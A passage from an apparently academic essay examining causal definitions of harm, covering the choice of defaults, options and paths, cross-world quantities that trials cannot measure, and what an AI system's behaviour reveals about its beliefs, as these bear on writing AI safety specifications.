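Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so under the comparative account Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. Beckers and colleagues get this answer by setting the default at Robin's utility without the clubs, so that H1 fails. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and Batman has bought him clubs before every season, the default is plausibly Robin's utility with the clubs, in which case Batman harms him by keeping them. Richens and colleagues make the same point using a default action rather than a default utility. Someone who keeps their own clubs harms nobody, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has already paid for harms the customer.

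The tipping example has the same causal structure, and a modeller could give it the same utilities. The default alone therefore makes the American customer's behaviour harmful and the European customer's harmless. No experiment on the waiter could show which default is right, because the two models predict the same outcomes for the waiter in all circumstances.

The choice of default can also change which action looks best. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a doctor can prescribe medication that keeps a patient stable but not fully well, with a utility of 0.5, or can operate, which will probably cure the patient completely but carries a small risk of death. If the default is full health, the medication does more expected harm than the operation. If the patient has long been used to life on the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the operation does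 some. A doctor who wants to minimise harm would therefore operate under the first default and prescribe under the second, although the risks are the same.

Parties with something at stake can also disagree about the default. Suppose an AI system that reads brain scans is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with the one that a doctor's diagnosis would probably have led to. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Beckers and colleagues describe this as a disagreement about the default. Their definition makes the disagreement clear, but a court would still have to resolve it.

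### Who lists the options

An autonomous car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car on a highway. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take control, which is too long, so the system steers into the safety fence and Bob is hurt. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 0 to hitting the stationary car, 0.5 to hitting the fence, and 1 to escaping unhurt. They also set the default utility to 1.

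The manufacturer's model contains two options, doing nothing and steering into the fence. If the modeller holds fixed that the car never hit the stationary car, not steering into the fence would have left Bob unhurt. This satisfies H1 and H2, so the system harmed him. But doing nothing would in fact have led to the worse crash, so H3 fails and the harm isn't strict. The manufacturer can argue that the system was justified in causing it.

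Bob says that if the system had alerted him, he could have swerved around the stationary car. If the modeller adds "alert the driver" as a third option and accepts Bob's claim, the system strictly harmed him. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the same dispute would be about the default, because the harm is 0 if the default is to do nothing and 0.5 if it is to alert Bob.

Tests could settle part of this by showing what drivers can do in eight seconds. But the manufacturer had designed the system never to alert a driver in this situation. Whether a model should include an option the designers ruled out depends on whether the question is about the system's choice or the designers'. A company that draws up the list of options for its own product can avoid a verdict of strict harm by leaving out the better ones.

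The verdict can also depend on how the options and the default combine. Suppose Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast-moving river. If the only alternative in the model is to let Betty drown, Veronica did not harm her. If the modeller adds the option of a rescue without a broken arm, Veronica harmed Betty if the default is being safe and uninjured, but not if the default is drowning. Beckers and colleagues consider drowning a defensible default, given Betty's situation.

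### Which paths to count

Richens and colleagues use two stories to show that a model and a default together may not settle the verdict. In one, Bob has two dollars and a thief called Eve is about to take both. Another thief, Alice, takes one first, which puts Bob on his guard and stops Eve. In the other story, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice can't stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death.

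The equations are the same in both stories. Bob's outcome is 2 if neither woman acts, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve acts. If the modeller counts every path from Alice's action, Eve would have acted if Alice hadn't, leaving Bob with 0, so Alice did him no harm. If the modeller holds Eve's behaviour fixed and counts only the direct path, Bob would have ended up with 2 without Alice, so the harm is 1.

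Richens and colleagues count only the direct path for the theft but every path for the shooting, because Alice fired in order to change what Eve would do to Bob. This matches what most people would say. But Alice's purpose is not a variable in either model, so the modeller has to know it already and choose the paths accordingly. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller "a significant extra degree of freedom to tailor the results".

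Their own definition has no such setting, and with a default of 2 it implies in both stories that Alice harmed Bob, but not strictly. To conclude that she harmed him only by stealing, they would have to choose a lower default for the shooting. That might be reasonable for someone facing torture, as it was for Betty in the river, but the verdict would then depend on the choice of default instead of the choice of paths.

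### Default actions against default utilities

A doctor prescribes a standard and reliable medicine, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But the most obvious default action is the standard treatment, which the doctor prescribed, and an action can't do harm compared with itself. They avoid this problem by comparing the outcome with a default utility, which needn't be the utility of any particular action.

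Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of right conduct. Someone who asks whether the medicine harmed the patient wants to know how the patient would have fared without it, so the default should be no treatment, which makes the harm positive. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues reply that this leaves open which actions may legitimately serve as defaults, and that there is little point in having a default if any action will do. The answer from Richens and colleagues saves the verdict, but it also means that one prescription has two defensible defaults, and that the choice between them has to depend on how the question is worded.

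Beckers and colleagues also argue that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so leaving patients untreated would be preferable to treatment 2. But an agent that maximises U − λh values no treatment at 0.5 and treatment 2 at 0.8 − 0.1λ, so it prefers treatment 2 if λ is less than 3. The objection does apply to a rule that forbids harm outright. If a safety specification required a medical AI system to cause no harm compared with no treatment, a system that refused every request would always satisfy it.

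The same trade-off has caused a dispute about precision medicine, which Beckers and colleagues connect to their own disagreement with Richens. Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating patients whenever the average effect is positive. Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to the probability that a patient who would have recovered untreated dies when treated. Beckers and colleagues note that this effectively makes leaving the patient untreated the default, so their objections to that default apply here too.

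In an appendix, Richens and colleagues present counterexamples to the rival definition. In the one that is hardest to answer, an officer could swim out to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. But a modeller who applies H2 may hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, and then a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier. So the officer's decision counts as harming the soldier, although nothing the officer could have done would have helped. Beckers and colleagues respond that such cases are a known difficulty for theories of actual causation in general, which some researchers handle by adding norms to the analysis, and they set the matter aside. They describe the difficulty fairly, but their definition of harm relies on actual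 causation, so it has the same problem.

Other counterexamples depend on what the word "harm" is for. Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If the default is the money Bob started with, H1 fails and Alice did no harm. Richens and colleagues find this unacceptable, since stealing is harmful whether or not somebody else makes up the loss. In another case, Batman keeps his golf clubs and a thief robs Robin. Batman didn't know that the thief would have been afraid to rob Robin if Robin had been holding a club. For Richens and colleagues, Batman merely failed to benefit Robin, but Beckers and colleagues hold that he harmed Robin by causing him to lose his belongings. They think their critics confuse harm with blame. Forest fires harm people without being to blame, and in their view a judgement of harm is morally neutral whether it concerns a fire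 or a person.

This disagreement matters more for a safety specification than the individual cases do. If the definition of harm is morally neutral, an AI assistant could count as harming a user by failing to prevent a robbery it knew nothing about, and developers would need a further theory of which harms to prohibit. If the definition already includes a judgement about obligations, as it often does with the defaults of Richens and colleagues, developers have to make that judgement before they can apply the definition.

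The definition of Beckers and colleagues is also hard to compute, because the modeller has to search through the alternative actions and the sets of variables to hold fixed. The time this takes probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small, and they note that the problem becomes much easier if the modeller holds nothing fixed, which often suffices. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition is intractable even for their own simple dosing model, because doses and outcomes vary continuously. Their formula is easier to calculate, but it requires the full structural causal model.

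### Why neither team offers a rule

Richens and colleagues decline to give a general rule for the default because they think "was it harmful?" is an incomplete question until somebody says what to compare with. No single default would suit every case. For example, if the default were always to withhold the golf clubs, the clerk who kept the customer's purchase would have done no harm. Richens and colleagues also reject taking the largest harm over all possible defaults, which would make treatment 1 harmful merely because treatment 2 would have suited some patients better. They think the context of a question usually implies the right comparison.

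Beckers and colleagues give a different reason. The default depends on background facts such as customs and what people are entitled to expect, and reasonable people may weigh these differently, as they do over euthanasia. They consider this flexibility a merit. But they say that anyone applying their definition needs guidelines for what counts as a reasonable default, and that they know of no work that provides such guidelines.

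In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues loosen the requirement slightly by replacing the single default with a range. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a present worth 15 to 20 dollars, a cheaper one is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and one within that range is neither. They also hope that experiments will show how people set defaults. In one study, participants chose differently between the same gambles in low-value and high-value contexts, as they would if the context changed their default. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the results would also fit a change in the participants' utilities. Even a clear finding would show only which defaults people use, not whether the family or the hospital is right.

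### Later attempts to fix the comparison

More recent work in computer science often takes the default from the application. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with systems that help a human expert make predictions. The default is the expert working alone, so the system can do harm only in cases the expert would have got right without it. The user sets a limit on average harm, and the method looks for system settings that keep harm below that limit. This default is easy to defend when the alternative to the system is an unaided expert, but a hospital choosing between two such systems would need a different one.

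*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pairs of actions, so a modeller doesn't have to choose one action as the fixed default. In each pair, one action has the better average outcome, and the harm rate is the proportion of people who do worse under it than they would have done under the other. For example, Treatment 2 would have a harm rate of 10 per cent compared with no treatment. But with many possible actions there are many harm rates, and somebody still has to decide which must be low.

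A definition of harm in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) keeps a baseline decision but uses the AI system's own internal model to calculate harm. For a case in which the baseline decision turned out well, the calculation is of how a different decision would have turned out according to that model. The verdict therefore also depends on whose model is used, because the system's model may differ from its developers', and an action that is harmless in one may be harmful in the other.

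Philosophers have looked for general principles instead. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman argues that a good baseline has to meet two requirements. It should hold external factors constant, because otherwise a treatment that slows a patient's decline would count as harmful whenever the patient ends up worse than before. It should also replace the action with something neutral. Suppose a man in a rage chokes someone he would have dismembered if he had not learned to control his anger. The choking leaves the victim better off than dismemberment would have, but it still harms him. Immerman concludes that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them.

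This comes closer to a rule than anything the two teams offer, and it gives the right answer about the allergic patient. Its implication for the clerk who keeps the customer's golf clubs is less clear, since keeping them looks like doing nothing to the customer. The word "neutral" is also a problem. Immerman acknowledges that defining a neutral action as one that neither helps nor harms would be circular. He thinks this circularity is acceptable in a test for accounts of harm and that there are ways to avoid it, but someone who has to calculate harm for an AI system would need to avoid it.

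Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, returns to comparison with the past, so that an event harms a person if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. On this view, if a passer-by pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car and the pedestrian skins a knee, the push is harmful. Immerman uses the same sort of case against such accounts, because the push saved the pedestrian's life. They are partly talking about different things, since Zhou means harm in some respect and Immerman means harm overall. A comparison with the past needs no default action. But a waiter who gets no tip is no poorer than before the meal, so even the American customer seems to have done no harm on this view.

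Another criticism gives a reason to use a fixed default. *Benefits are Better than Harms* (2024) argues that the original comparative account violates a plausible condition that a harmful act can't leave someone much better off than a beneficial alternative would have. This can happen because the account compares each act with what would have happened without it, which may differ from one act to the next. A single default removes the problem when outcomes are certain, because every harmful act then leaves the person below the default and every beneficial act leaves them above it.

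Some philosophers doubt that there are facts about harm beyond such comparisons. According to Alastair Norcross, we can say that an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another, but not that it simply harms them. This is close to the position of Richens and colleagues. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston argues against Norcross that we can say an act simply harms someone. If Norcross is right, the requirement "the system must not harm users" is incomplete until its author specifies what to compare the system's behaviour with. Even if Eggleston is right and the requirement can be complete as it stands, a developer who wants to calculate whether a system meets it still has to put some comparison into the model.

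## Which modelling choices evidence can settle

Experiments could settle some parts of a causal model, such as which of Carey's diagrams fits a given system, but no data can settle the right default for harm. The eight modelling choices fall into three kinds. A choice is testable if some possible experiment would show which option is right. It is factual but untestable if the options describe the world differently but predict the same results for every experiment on the model's variables. It is a value judgement if people who agree on all the facts can still choose differently.

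### Sorting the eight choices

Most of the eight turn out to be mixed, because evidence settles one part of the choice and leaves another part open.

| Choice | What experiments can settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Whether an omitted variable affects the result | Which question the model should answer (value judgement) |
| Values | Whether cases that share a value behave differently | Which options the agent should have had (value judgement) |
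| Arrows | Whether changing one variable changes another | Little, if somebody can change the variable on its own |
| Equations | How often each outcome follows each action | What would have happened to the same individual under another action (untestable fact) |
| Background factors | How common a factor is, once someone can measure it | How unmeasured factors link the outcomes of different actions (untestable fact) |
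| Utility | What a given person prefers | Whose preferences count (value judgement) |
| Default | What follows a given default on average | Which default to use (value judgement) |
| Paths | Whether a path exists | Whether to count it (value judgement) |

Arrows are the clearest testable choice, but only if the experiment is possible. In the recommender example, nobody can set a user's opinion directly to see whether it affects clicks. An experimenter could show the user a persuasive film, but the film might also change their mood or knowledge, which could affect clicks too. Some statisticians therefore allow interventions only on certain variables. In his *Comment on "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, Shpitser (2022) mentions a common standard, that one can at least conceive of a randomised trial with that variable as the treatment. The arrow from posts to opinions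 easily meets this standard, while the arrow from opinions to clicks is doubtful. The arrow from opinions to clicks is still testable, because if films, conversations and news reports all changed opinions and all had the same effect on clicks, that would be good evidence for it.

Experiments can also show that a model has too few variables. In the mobile game, the designers could teach some newcomers to use maces without matching them against a mace-wielder, and see what they buy. If the lessons change their purchases, the diagram needs a variable for skill. But no experiment can show that a set of variables is complete. Experiments also can't determine what a model is for, which was part of the dispute over Bob's crash.

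Facts bear on the value judgements too. Researchers can ask a child whether it wants an ice cream, count how many diners leave a tip, and look for evidence that Alice shot Bob to spare him torture. Where the custom is clear, the default is arguably a factual matter, but someone who considers tipping unjust can accept all the statistics and still deny that the American customer harmed the waiter.

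It is hardest to say whether evidence can settle the choice of equations and background factors. Carey gives the example of two models of a sprinkler and a lawn. In the first, nine lawns in ten are green exactly when the sprinkler is on, and the tenth is green exactly when it is off. In the second, eight lawns in ten are green exactly when the sprinkler is on, one is always green and one never is. In both models, 90 per cent of lawns are green with the sprinkler on and 10 per cent with it off. (Carey's printed probabilities for the second model are slightly off, and the ones here are corrected so that the two models agree on these percentages.) Turning sprinklers on and off at random therefore couldn't show which model was true, even though the sprinkler ruins one lawn in ten in the first model and none in the second.

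The two models describe different lawns, so the choice between them is factual even if no experiment on their variables could settle it. A botanist who discovered that some grass rots when watered would have a reason to prefer the first. The choice is untestable only as long as those variables are all that anyone can measure.

### Why a perfect trial can't measure harm

Harm depends on this sort of fact. It is a cross-world quantity because, to find out whether either of the two treatments harmed a patient compared with no treatment, a researcher would have to see the same person both treated and untreated.

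Randomisation solves this problem for averages. If treatment is assigned at random, the untreated group shows how the treated group would have fared on average without it. But it doesn't show which of the treated patients would have lived without treatment, and harm depends on how each patient would fare both with and without it.

The survival rates do limit how large the harm can be. Let h be the proportion of patients whom the treatment kills but who would have lived without it. Half of all patients live if untreated. This half includes the patients whom treatment would kill, so the proportion who live either way is 0.5 − h. If everyone is treated, 80 per cent live, so treatment saves 0.8 − (0.5 − h) = 0.3 + h. The remaining 0.2 − h die either way. No proportion can be negative, so h is at least 0 and at most 0.2.

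| Proportion of patients | In general | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 0.5 − h | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Live only if treated | 0.3 + h | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Live only if untreated | h | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Die either way | 0.2 − h | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Every column gives a survival rate of 50 per cent without treatment and 80 per cent with it. A trial with millions of patients, perfect randomisation and no dropouts would measure those two rates exactly, but h could still be anything from 0 to 0.2. The results would fit the harmless treatment, the harmful one, and a worse one under which every treated patient who died would have lived without treatment.

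The same reasoning works for any pair of survival rates. If p₀ is the survival rate under the default and p₁ the rate under the action, then

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ harm ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}.

These bounds make it much easier to prove harm than to rule it out. If a treatment lowers survival from 80 to 50 per cent, at least 30 per cent of all patients must be people whom it kills and who would have lived without it. But the upper bound is close to zero only when almost everyone survives with the treatment or almost nobody survives without it. If half the patients survive both with and without a sugar pill that does nothing, the possible harm still runs from 0 to 50 per cent of patients, because the data would also fit a pill that killed half of them and saved the other half. A safety specification that required proof of harmlessness from outcome data alone would therefore reject almost everything.

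### What narrows the range

The quickest way to narrow the range is to assume that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. This assumption, known as monotonicity, fixes the harm at 0. It is right for treatment 1, but it assumes what a safety test is supposed to check. We could instead assume that how patients would fare with the treatment is independent of how they would fare without it. The harm is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is right for treatment 2 and wrong for treatment 1. The trial gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

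It is better to measure the hidden factor, because this can make an untestable question testable. Suppose doctors develop a test for the allergy to treatment 2 and run the trial again. Among the 20 per cent who are allergic, everyone who gets the treatment dies and half of the untreated survive. Since no allergic patient survives the treatment, it harms the half who would have survived without it. Among the other 80 per cent, everyone who gets the treatment lives, so it harms nobody. Total harm is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and calculating it requires no assumption about individual patients.

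The better test shows how much harm the harmful treatment does, but it can't show that treatment 1 is harmless. Suppose a test identifies the 40 per cent of patients who don't respond to treatment 1. Half of them survive with the treatment and half survive without it. As with the sugar pill, those rates are consistent with any harm between 0 and 0.5 within this group, or between 0 and 0.2 among all patients, so the range is as wide as before. To rule out harm, doctors would need to know something about how the drug works, for instance that these patients' bodies break it down before it can act.

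Records of patients' own choices can also help. Suppose that patients who know they are allergic to treatment 2 refuse it. Hospital records would then show that 80 per cent of patients accept the treatment and all live, and that half of the 20 per cent who refuse it die. The trial data show that only 80 per cent of patients would survive if everyone were treated. The patients who accept account for all of those survivors, so everyone who refuses would have died if treated. Half of them, or 10 per cent of all patients, lived without treatment, so harm is again 0.1. The researchers can work this out without knowing about the allergy, but they must know that the trial and the records cover the same kind of patients and that the treatment works the same way whether or not a patient chose it.

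If an outcome is reversible, researchers can try both actions on the same individual, provided that nothing relevant changes in between. For example, a gardener can run the sprinkler one month and leave it off the next. The comparison can be exact for software. Developers can save the state of a simulated environment, let an agent take one action, then restore that state with the same random numbers and try the other action. They can then measure harm inside the simulation by comparing the two outcomes. They can also compare an AI system's own decisions by changing one input and running it again. But they cannot restore a user to a saved state, and simulating a user requires further modelling choices.

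### What behaviour reveals about an AI's beliefs

Developers may also want to know whether a system itself regards its decisions as harmful or unfair. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (by Bellot, Richens and Everitt) treats the system as if its own structural causal model guided its decisions. It works out how much an observer can infer about that model from the system's decisions and their results. The main assumption, called grounding, is that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it.

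Even then, very different internal models can fit the same behaviour. In the paper's running example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients' health and blood pressure. Doctors now give every patient another drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. One internal model that fits everything seen so far predicts good outcomes for 20 per cent of patients with the first treatment and 80 per cent with the second. Another, which fits equally well, predicts 80 and 40 per cent. The AI's choice of treatment therefore depends on which model it has, but the developers can find out which of the two it is by testing the AI on patients who take the additional drug.

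No such test is available for the paper's measure of fairness. The measure compares the utility that the AI expects for the members of one group with the utility it would expect for the same people if they had belonged to another group and its decision had stayed the same. The fairness gap is the second figure minus the first, and the AI counts as intending to be fair if the gap is zero. Utility runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the group's members have an average utility of 0.6. Grounding means that the AI expects this figure too. But in the AI's model, the same people's expected utility as members of the other group could be anything from 0 to 1, so the gap could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.4.

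A different average would shift this interval, but its width is always 1 and it always includes zero. Behaviour can therefore never show that an AI regards its decisions as fair, nearly fair or unfair.

The problem remains even without the cross-world comparison. An appendix to the paper covers direct discrimination, which compares the results of setting a person's group to one value or the other while holding everything else fixed. Behaviour affects the bounds on this quantity, but simple arithmetic shows that they are always at least 1 apart and always include zero. This is because the observer has seen what happens when the decision varies, but has never seen anyone change a person's group while holding everything else fixed.

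Behaviour reveals more about perceived harm, although the theorem behind this claim needs correcting. In both the June 2025 preprint and the conference version of *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, the theorem implies that harm in the treatment example is between 0.3 and 0.5. That is actually the range for the probability that a patient would live either way. The proof correctly equates harm with the probability that a person does well under the default and badly under the chosen action, but then uses the bounds for doing well under both. Comparing an action with itself confirms the mistake. The harm should be zero, but for an action with a survival rate of 80 per cent, the printed formula implies a harm of at least 0.6.

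With the correct formula, the bounds for a grounded AI are the same as for the trial. If the AI knows that survival is 50 per cent without treatment and 80 per cent with it, it can believe that anywhere from zero to 20 per cent of all patients would die with treatment but live without it. The paper's general conclusion still holds, because the AI's behaviour does limit what it can believe about harm. But two AIs could make all the same decisions even if one believes the treatment kills one patient in ten and the other believes it kills nobody.

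These limits weaken if the observer's assumptions are only roughly true. In the blood-pressure example, the data imply that the AI can't expect the second treatment to do worse than the first by more than 0.4. If the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong, this limit rises to 0.55 under one plausible allowance for error. If its beliefs are correct but it pursues a proxy for health, and the proxy is also good in at least 90 per cent of the cases where measured health is good, the limit is 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to measured health, the limit is 1, which means the data rule nothing out.

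### Using the agent's own model

One research goal listed on the conference poster for *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* is to define harm and fairness inside the agent's own causal model. This is appealing because developers would no longer have to choose the variables, arrows and equations, which the agent's model would already contain.

The proposal requires agents to have such models, and there are theoretical reasons to think capable agents do. According to Carey, Richens and Everitt argued in 2024 that an agent must know the causal structure of its environment to achieve its goals robustly under many different interventions. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves a related result, that any agent able to handle a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that it needs a more accurate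 model to perform better or achieve more complex goals. The paper also shows that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy.

These theorems apply to any agent that meets their conditions, but they don't establish whether a particular system does. Carey cites studies of chess and Othello programs as evidence about existing systems, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* cites a growing number of studies that find world models in large language models. But a model can track the pieces on a board, or predict what follows a move, without containing an answer to a cross-world question.

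Carey gives three reasons for caution. The first is that real systems can't respond well to every possible change in their environment, so the 2024 theorem doesn't guarantee that they have a full causal model. This reason weakens as systems become more general. The second is that a system may store its causal knowledge across millions of weights, where developers can't easily read or change it. The 2025 extraction result partly addresses this, at least for agents that meet its conditions.

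Carey's remaining reason is the most serious one for a definition of harm. The 2024 theorem implies only that agents can predict the effects of interventions. Cross-world questions concern combinations of events that can't occur together, so an agent has less reason to have learned the answers. Suppose a medical AI is rewarded in training for patients' survival. It needs to know that either of the two treatments raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent. But whether the patients who die would have lived untreated makes no difference to its reward, so training doesn't favour the right answer over a wrong one. If developers extracted a complete structural causal model from this system, the model's figure for harm could be 0, 0.1 or 0.2, and the system would have performed equally well in each case. By using that figure, the developers would replace their own untested assumption with another untested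 assumption, taken from the system.

The agent's model is more useful for judging intent. Carey's definition of intent uses a model of what the agent believes, since an agent that mistakenly thinks a medicine is poison may intend to harm the patient who takes it. The mistaken belief is evidence of what the agent intends, but it is only an error in a model used to judge whether patients come to harm.

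### Should anyone use cross-world quantities?

Some statisticians would leave cross-world quantities out of decisions. Philip Dawid has argued for more than two decades for a decision-theoretic approach to causation. According to Shpitser, it avoids counterfactual quantities and treats causal inference as a way of helping people make decisions. On this approach, a doctor needs to know how likely a patient is to live with each treatment. The two treatments are then equally good for any patient the doctor knows nothing else about.

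Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud have objected more specifically to counterfactual harm as a standard for personalised medicine. In Carey's summary, their criticism is that identifying a cross-world quantity normally requires assumptions that no experiment could test even in principle. Sarvet and Stensrud allow exceptions only for degenerate cases. The allergy test is one such case, because it works only if every allergic patient dies when treated.

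The objection is strong against a rule that penalises harm. Suppose two teams analyse the same drug with the same perfect trial data, but one assumes monotonicity and the other assumes independence. An agent that maximises U − λh might prescribe the drug under the first team's model and withhold it under the second's. No future patient's outcome would show which team was right. Dawid's approach avoids this problem because it does not use h.

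But some questions about harm aren't about what to do next. A court may have to decide whether a drug killed a particular patient who would otherwise have lived, and it can't tell from survival rates. Shpitser, who takes no side in the debate over counterfactuals, makes a related criticism of Dawid's approach, which is that much causal research aims to establish how things are related, without any particular decision in view. Doctors also seem to care about this kind of harm when they choose treatments. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer a treatment that never kills anyone who would have lived to one that does, even if the recovery rates are equal. If that preference is reasonable, refusing to estimate h because it is hard to measure means ignoring something that matters.

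Defenders of counterfactual harm can also reply that a cautious decision doesn't require an exact figure. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published bounds on such quantities in 2000, and Richens and colleagues note that upper bounds on harm are available even when the structural causal model is unknown, so an agent can act on the worst case. For either treatment, the greatest possible harm is 0.2, so the worst-case score is 0.8 − 0.2λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. The agent treats the patient if λ is below 1.5, without relying on any untestable assumption.

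However, acting on the worst case can lead the agent to withhold treatments it should prescribe. If λ is 2, the worst-case score is 0.4 and the agent withholds both treatments. With the true figures for harm, treatment 1 would score 0.8 and treatment 2 would score 0.6, so even an agent this averse to harm should prescribe either of them rather than nothing. Withholding both reduces survival from 80 to 50 per cent to avoid a harm that is at most half the worst-case figure.

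Sensitivity analysis is less drastic. The analyst varies h across its possible range and reports where the decision changes. With λ at 2, treatment is better than no treatment as long as h is below 0.15. Doctors may have good reason to think that a drug kills fewer than 15 per cent of patients who would have lived, perhaps from what they know of its side effects, even if they can't say whether the true figure is 0 or 0.1. In that case the untestable part of the model makes no difference to whether they should treat. It still matters for choosing between the two treatments. Their survival rates are equal, so the one with the lower h scores better, and the trial allows the same range of h for both.

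## The argument that the alignment problem has only been moved

The relocation argument builds on the fact that no amount of evidence settles some modelling choices. Critics have made parts of this argument, often about causation in general. A reader of Hammond and colleagues objected that somebody first has to divide the world into variables. Beckers and colleagues complained that choosing paths lets a modeller tailor the results. In a review of *Actual Causality*, a 2016 book by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, Rosenberg and Glymour accuse him of patching his theory with ad hoc corrections. Halpern agrees that his approach moves the question, but he regards this as an advantage. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), he writes that it moves disputes about causation "to the right arena", where people debate which model better represents the world.

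Applied to alignment, these complaints add up to an argument in four steps. The wording is a reconstruction.

1. Different acceptable models of the same situation give different verdicts.
2. Nothing in the specification picks out one of these models.
3. Picking one takes the same knowledge of the world and of people's values that developers lacked when they found alignment hard.
4. So developers gain nothing by writing a causal specification.

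The tipping example already supports the first premise. But a defender could reply that many conflicting verdicts come from models that are too sparse, and that the verdict will stop changing once the modeller adds enough detail. Halpern and Hitchcock proposed a test that uses a series of ever larger models. If the verdict stops changing at some point in the series, there is strong reason to accept the model at that point. If it keeps alternating, a lawyer could object to any model in the series. They noted that nobody had worked out when verdicts stay stable.

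### Adding detail to a model

Halpern (2014) took up the problem in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, considering only added variables that leave existing knowledge intact. A larger model is a conservative extension of a smaller one if every old variable still responds the same way to every setting of the other old variables. He compares extending a model this way to looking at the same scene through a better magnifying glass.

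Suppose a drive fails and a user loses a file. A minute later, an AI assistant that hasn't detected the failure carries out a command to delete the file. Did the deletion cause the loss?

Halpern's theorems use the definition of causation that he and Pearl published in 2005. Under this definition, an action caused an outcome if the outcome depends on the action in some contingency, which the modeller may create by giving other variables values they didn't actually have. As a safeguard, the action must still lead to the outcome in that contingency even if the modeller returns some of the other variables to their actual values. Here are five models of the lost file, each a conservative extension of the one above it.

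| Variable added | The file is lost if | Did the deletion cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| None (the failure is a background fact) | always | No |
| Whether the drive failed | the drive failed or the assistant deleted the file | Yes |
| Whether the deletion erased an intact file | the drive failed or the deletion erased an intact file | No |
| Whether the damage to the drive is permanent | the deletion erased an intact file, or the drive failed and either the damage is permanent or the assistant deleted the file | Yes |
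| Whether the deletion ruined a possible repair | the deletion erased an intact file, or the drive failed permanently, or the deletion ruined a possible repair | No |

In the second model, the modeller can suppose that the drive had kept working. The file's survival would then have depended on the assistant, so the deletion counts as a cause. The third model includes the fact that the deletion didn't erase an intact file. If the modeller supposes a working drive but holds that fact fixed, the deletion no longer leads to the loss, and the safeguard rules it out as a cause. (Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle rules out Billy's throw in the same way.) The fourth model adds the possibility that the damage was repairable, in which case a technician could have recovered the file unless the assistant had deleted it. The fifth model includes the fact that this did not happen.

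The variables that the five models share affect one another in the same way in every model. Halpern proved that a series like this can alternate forever, and that one can be built from any model in which two independent events both happened. He calls the result "somewhat disconcerting".

Halpern's remedy is a normality ordering, which ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. A world is a complete list of values for the model's variables. A modeller may appeal to a contingency only if the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one. Halpern then assumes that it is abnormal for any newly added variable to depart from its equation. Under that assumption, adding variables can change the answer about a single event at most once, from "yes" to "no". The answer about two events taken together can still go from "no" to "yes" and back to "no", as in his example of two scanners that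 record the same vote, but it can't go from "yes" to "no" and back to "yes".

In the lost-file example, the assumption would keep the answer at "no" throughout, because the modeller could no longer suppose that the drive had worked or that the damage was repairable. But a working drive is more normal than a broken one, so the modeller has to treat the failure as normal to get the stable answer. Halpern acknowledges that the assumption is strong, since it amounts to treating what actually happened as normal for the new variables. He thinks it is often reasonable in practice, because the variables people leave out usually take their expected values. That is less reassuring for judgements of harm, since people tend to investigate harm when something unexpected has happened.

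### The definition used for harm

Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's simpler definition from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) instead of the 2005 definition. It lets the modeller hold other variables only at their actual values, and they use it without a normality ordering. The stability theorem therefore doesn't cover their definition of harm as it stands.

However, a lemma in Halpern's stability paper does apply. It shows that a conservative extension never changes what the old variables would do if somebody set some of them. All three conditions for harm depend on such counterfactuals. Suppose a small model implies that a different action would have led to a better outcome while certain variables kept their actual values. The larger model implies the same, and the modeller can hold the same variables fixed. So if an action harmed someone in the small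 model, it harmed them in every conservative extension, provided that the utilities and the default stay the same. An extension can still change the verdict from "no harm" to "harm", as it did for Batman's heart attack. The same goes for strict harm.

Under this definition, the answer is "no" in all five models of the lost file. Neither the drive's failure nor its permanence depends on the deletion, so both keep their actual values when the modeller removes the deletion, and the file is still lost.

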